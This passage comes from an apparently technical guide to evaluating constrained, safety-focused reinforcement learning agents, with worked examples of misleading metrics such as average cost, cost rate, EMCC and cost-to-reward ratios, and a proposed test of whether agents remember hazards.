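8. Report the spread over training runs, and count the runs that met the threshold.

How actions are chosen in step 3 can change the result. At d = 25, the best delivery agent takes the short route through the yard with probability 0.625. If the test always used the agent's most probable action, the agent would take that route every time, and the test would measure a cost of 40 instead of the policy's expected cost of 25.

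The five runs in Step 2 are based on a test in *CRAX* that used 20 runs of each method on eight tasks. The 95 per cent margin of error on the final scores was about 90 per cent of the average with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Further runs reduced it only slowly. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar scores by chance, so the margin looked smaller than it did with all 20. Many experiments on constrained agents use only three to six runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

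An average over runs can also hide a dangerous run. Five runs with costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 120 have an average cost of 24, which appears to meet a threshold of 25.

Unequal tuning can also reverse a ranking. On a pushing task in *CRAX*, changing one general PPO setting raised the returns of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, which limits each policy update and had previously led.

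### Higher return above the threshold

If the delivery agent takes the short route with probability 0.8, it earns a reward of 8.8 at a cost of 32. The best feasible policy earns 7.75 at a cost of 25. Any agent can earn the extra 1.05 by taking the short route more often, so the gain doesn't come from better learning.

A fair comparison holds cost equal, for example by plotting return against cost at several thresholds. At a cost of 32, the best possible delivery agent earns 8.8, so an agent that earned only 8 at that cost would be poor, even though 8 is more than 7.75.

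*CRAX* awards a win to the agent with the highest return among those with a cost below 25. Over 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPO-Lag stayed within the limit 96 per cent of the time but won only twice. P3O, the version of PPO with a penalty for exceeding the limit, stayed within it 71 per cent of the time and won eight times. Someone who needs one method to be safe on every task would prefer PPO-Lag, so the table should show how often each method stays within the limit as well as how often it wins.

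### Low cost from an agent that learned little

When the safety cost comes from breaking a speed limit, a robot can keep it low by moving slowly. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, an agent that mixed old experience into PPO's updates on the damaged HalfCheetah had a total cost of 667, less than a tenth of plain PPO's, although it had no safety mechanism. Its return was 505, about a quarter of PPO's. The study attributes the low cost to slow learning.

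This agent would look nearly as safe as PID Lagrangian if judged by cost alone, even though PID Lagrangian's return was almost three times as high. Step 7 therefore compares each agent's return with that of an agent that stands still. If the returns are similar, the low cost is no evidence that the agent learned to do the task safely.

### Episodes over the limit

Because d limits only the average cost, the worst episodes must be measured separately. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* does this for trained agents on PointGoal1, with 100 episodes per training run.

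| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the average cost limit of 25, and it had learned little of the task. Its average cost was 19, of which the worst tenth of episodes contributed 13.9, so the remaining episodes averaged less than 6. Under stricter constraints, return on this task fell towards zero while the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130. On two speed-limit tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit without losing their return.

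The share of episodes that exceed the cost budget does not show how far they exceed it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents on an Ant task. One exceeded its budget in 18.4 per cent of episodes, by about 12 on average, and the other in 35.6 per cent, by about 6. Multiplying the share by the average excess gives about 2.2 for both. Whether rare large violations are worse than frequent small ones depends on the harm that a unit of cost represents.

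### Cost during training

The usual measure of training cost is the cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of training steps. It measures wear or damage well if every unit of cost does the same harm, but it averages safe periods with unsafe ones. Suppose an agent's episodes each have a cost of 50 in the first half of training and 0 in the second. With episodes of 1,000 steps, its cost rate is 0.025, the same as for an agent with a cost of 25 in every episode.

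*CRAX* adds a measure that counts only the excess:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(J_C − d, 0) / d

At d = 25, it gives 0.5 for the agent that started at 50 and 0 for the one that stayed at 25.

On a task where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit, four constrained methods all finished within the cost threshold, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the threshold itself. P3O also learned fastest on average over the eight tasks, so a comparison of learning speed alone would have favoured the method with the most violations. The PID version of PPO-Lag violated the constraint less than PPO-Lag on every task where either exceeded the threshold.

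### Long unsafe stretches and brief ones

Eckel and colleagues propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, to separate long unsafe stretches from scattered brief ones during training. The calculation works as follows:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
2. For each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, keep the largest of these values.
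3. Divide training into thirds, and average the batch values in each third. To focus on the worst behaviour, average only the highest tenth of them.

Two 100-step episodes can have the same total cost of 12 but different values. In one, the robot drives straight through a hazard and spends 12 consecutive steps inside it, which gives a value of 0.12. In the other, it touches the edge of a hazard four times for three steps each, which gives 0.03. Eckel and colleagues argue that the long stretch is more harmful and less informative, because brief contacts show the agent where the boundary is.

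Dividing by the episode's length matters when an accident ends the episode. A robot that falls after 20 steps, including 16 consecutive unsafe ones, has a cost of only 16, but dividing by the length gives 0.8. On a hopping task, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode early in training than another constrained method, partly because its episodes were shorter. TRPO-Lag's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

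Eckel and colleagues also built a small task in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle, with 50 steps per episode and d = 5. On the hardest level, CPO had the same cost rate as WCSAC, a version of SAC-Lag that constrains the average over the worst outcomes. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC had much longer unsafe stretches. Although CPO explored more safely by this measure, its final policy violated the constraint with an average cost of 8.28, while WCSAC's final policy had an average cost of 0.01.

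A low EMCC can also come from an unsafe policy that has stopped exploring. On three of the four levels, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC at the end of training because it took a short path straight through the forbidden area. It took about nine unsafe steps per episode, nearly twice the limit. Nine consecutive steps out of 50 is 0.18, which matches its EMCC on one of these levels.

Larger batches also raise EMCC because they are more likely to contain a very bad episode. If the longest unsafe run covers 80 per cent of one episode in 100 and 20 per cent of each of the others, averaging the highest tenth of the batches gives an EMCC of 0.26 with one episode per batch and 0.77 with ten, for the same behaviour. CPO's lower EMCC in the forbidden-circle task is convincing because CPO used batches of ten, while WCSAC used batches of one.

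The result on PointCircle1 is less certain. TRPO-Lag's EMCC in the middle third was 0.77 and SAC-Lag's was 0.26, but TRPO-Lag used 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lag used one. SAC-Lag's cost rate was also nearly twice TRPO-Lag's. EMCC is therefore useful alongside the cost rate when batch sizes are equal, but it can't replace the cost rate.

### Cost saved for each unit of reward lost

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train agents on examples from people without showing the agents any costs. Their study sets no threshold d. To choose between methods, they compare each agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), which ignores cost, and compute

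ratio = percentage of cost saved / percentage of reward lost

This measure does not show whether an agent meets the cost threshold. For the delivery agent, taking the short route with probability p instead of always saves a share 1 − p of the cost and loses a share 0.6(1 − p) of the return. The ratio of cost saved to return lost is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for every p below 1. An agent with p = 0.9 has a cost of 36, which exceeds the threshold, but scores the same as the best feasible agent.

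The ratio can even favour the more dangerous agent. The table shows results on a Car Push task. ICRL learns a constraint from the examples, SAC-GAIL imitates them, and SafeQIL is the method that Papadopoulos and Vouros propose.

| Method | Return | Cost | Cost saved | Reward lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.50 | 245.36 | – | – | – |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 87.97 | 64.1% | 49.3% | 1.30 |
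| ICRL | 1.15 | 178.81 | 27.1% | 23.3% | 1.16 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57.20 | 76.7% | 141.3% | 0.54 |

ICRL scores more than twice as high as SafeQIL, although its cost is three times SafeQIL's and seven times the customary threshold of 25. All three methods would exceed that threshold, and SafeQIL's negative return also makes it a poor choice. Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculate a stricter version of the score that penalises variation between runs. SafeQIL beats ICRL on this version, but SAC-GAIL still comes first, with an average cost of 88.

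The ratio also fails when an agent is better on both measures. The human demonstrators earned a reward of 7.46 on this task with zero cost. By the formula, they saved 100 per cent of the cost and lost −397 per cent of the reward, so their ratio is −0.25, the lowest of all.

When the cost limit d is known, it is simpler to discard the policies that exceed it and compare the returns of the rest. If none meets the limit, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) offers a comparison that doesn't use a ratio and drops an algorithm only if another has both a higher reward and a lower violation. That rule would keep all three methods in the table and leave the choice between them to the designer.

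### Vision-language signals in a driving test

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) tested whether a model trained on pictures and text could warn a driving agent of danger. The model, CLIP, scores how well an image matches a description. The agent gets a small reward bonus when the scene matches descriptions of safe driving. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises when scenes match descriptions of danger, averaged over many episodes. The rest of the algorithm is PPO-Lag.

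A catastrophe here means an episode with a cost above 100, four times the threshold. The table gives the share of such episodes in a driving simulator.

| Setting | Training runs per method | PPO-Lag | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The catastrophe rate fell by 12.2 percentage points in the hard setting (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 21.8) and rose by 18.7 points in the easy one. The size of the improvement in the hard setting is uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same settings, the rates differed by about 7 to 8 points, and by 11.5 points on the four hard runs that shared the same seeds.

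Part of the improvement may also come from driving less. In the hard setting, 28.6 per cent of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent for PPO-Lag. The average return improved from −653 to −468, so inactivity may not explain all of the improvement. The evaluation roads came from the training pool, so the results do not show how the agents would drive on new roads.

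Tetteh and Fleming looked for early warnings in a separate race-car task, but not in the driving simulator itself. They compared CLIP's scores in the last 1 to 40 steps before a collision with its scores at other times. No score rose before collisions. The danger score was lower on average, whereas a useful alarm would rise. The safe-driving score also fell, which could in principle serve as a warning, but the danger score fell with it. The danger term also had almost no effect on training, since removing it changed λ by at most 0.00036, so it was not what reduced catastrophes in the hard setting.

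The race-car task also shows that cost can mislead when no agent solves the task. No policy completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 episodes. Across six groups of agents, average cost correlated at 0.98 with distance travelled, so a low cost largely meant that the car had not gone far. Much of this correlation comes from two groups that drove much further than the rest. The other four travelled similar distances, but their average costs still varied by a factor of 2.5.

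Two other results from this task support steps 1 and 4 of the procedure. One group with CLIP had a return of 31.8 in the training records but only 0.06 without the bonus. Its catastrophe rate was 5.5 points higher than that of a PPO-Lag agent with matching settings, and 10.3 points lower than that of one with different settings.

### A proposed test of memory

None of these measures shows whether an agent remembers a danger. A low final cost may mean that it remembers, that it no longer meets the danger, or that it avoids everything. The following test is a proposal for telling these apart in a simulator:

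1. Train the agent until it reliably avoids one kind of hazard. Save a copy of the policy and about 100 starting states from which it used to have accidents. Choose a hazard that the best policy at d would avoid, since otherwise returning to it may be correct.
2. Remove the hazard and continue training until the replay buffer contains no examples of it. Repeat with several lengths of avoidance.
3. Put the hazard back, freeze the policy and run it from the saved states. Count the episodes with a repeat violation.
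4. Run it from safe states that resemble the hazard, such as the same approach with the hazard moved just off the path, and measure the return. The agent's sensors must be able to tell these states from dangerous ones, or caution would be reasonable.
5. Let learning resume, and count the unsafe steps until the agent avoids the hazard as well as before.

The test compares the agent with a memory against three others: the saved copy of the policy, the same algorithm without a memory, and an agent that has never met the hazard. Suppose the inexperienced agent has an accident in 60 of 100 episodes and the saved copy in 5. After long avoidance, the agent without a memory has 35 accidents and the one with a memory has 8. The first has kept (60 − 35)/(60 − 5), or 45 per cent, of what it learned, and the second 95 per cent. If both earn a reward of 10 in the safe states, the memory has worked without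 making the agent too cautious there. If the agent with the memory earns only 4, much of its apparent memory may be general caution.

MICE would be an interesting case because it stores only the previous policy's unsafe states, so its memory would be empty by step 3. Adding a few permanent examples of the hazard would show whether they prevent repeat violations, and step 4 would show how much they reduce reward.

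Some existing experiments resemble parts of this test. In the robot-arm experiment of *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, CPO's cost spiked again when a task returned, but the coffee mug was present in every task, so the arm never went long without the hazard. The SafeAdapt experiment is closer to step 3, because it retested agents on the first frozen lake after they had trained on a second. It did not vary how long avoidance lasted or measure reward separately in safe squares that resembled the old holes.

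Mani and colleagues' island experiment is relevant to step 4 because it compared the values agents assigned to shore and inland cells, but it did not include a long period away from the water. No published study appears to have measured both an agent's repeat violations after long avoidance and the same agent's reward in similar safe states.
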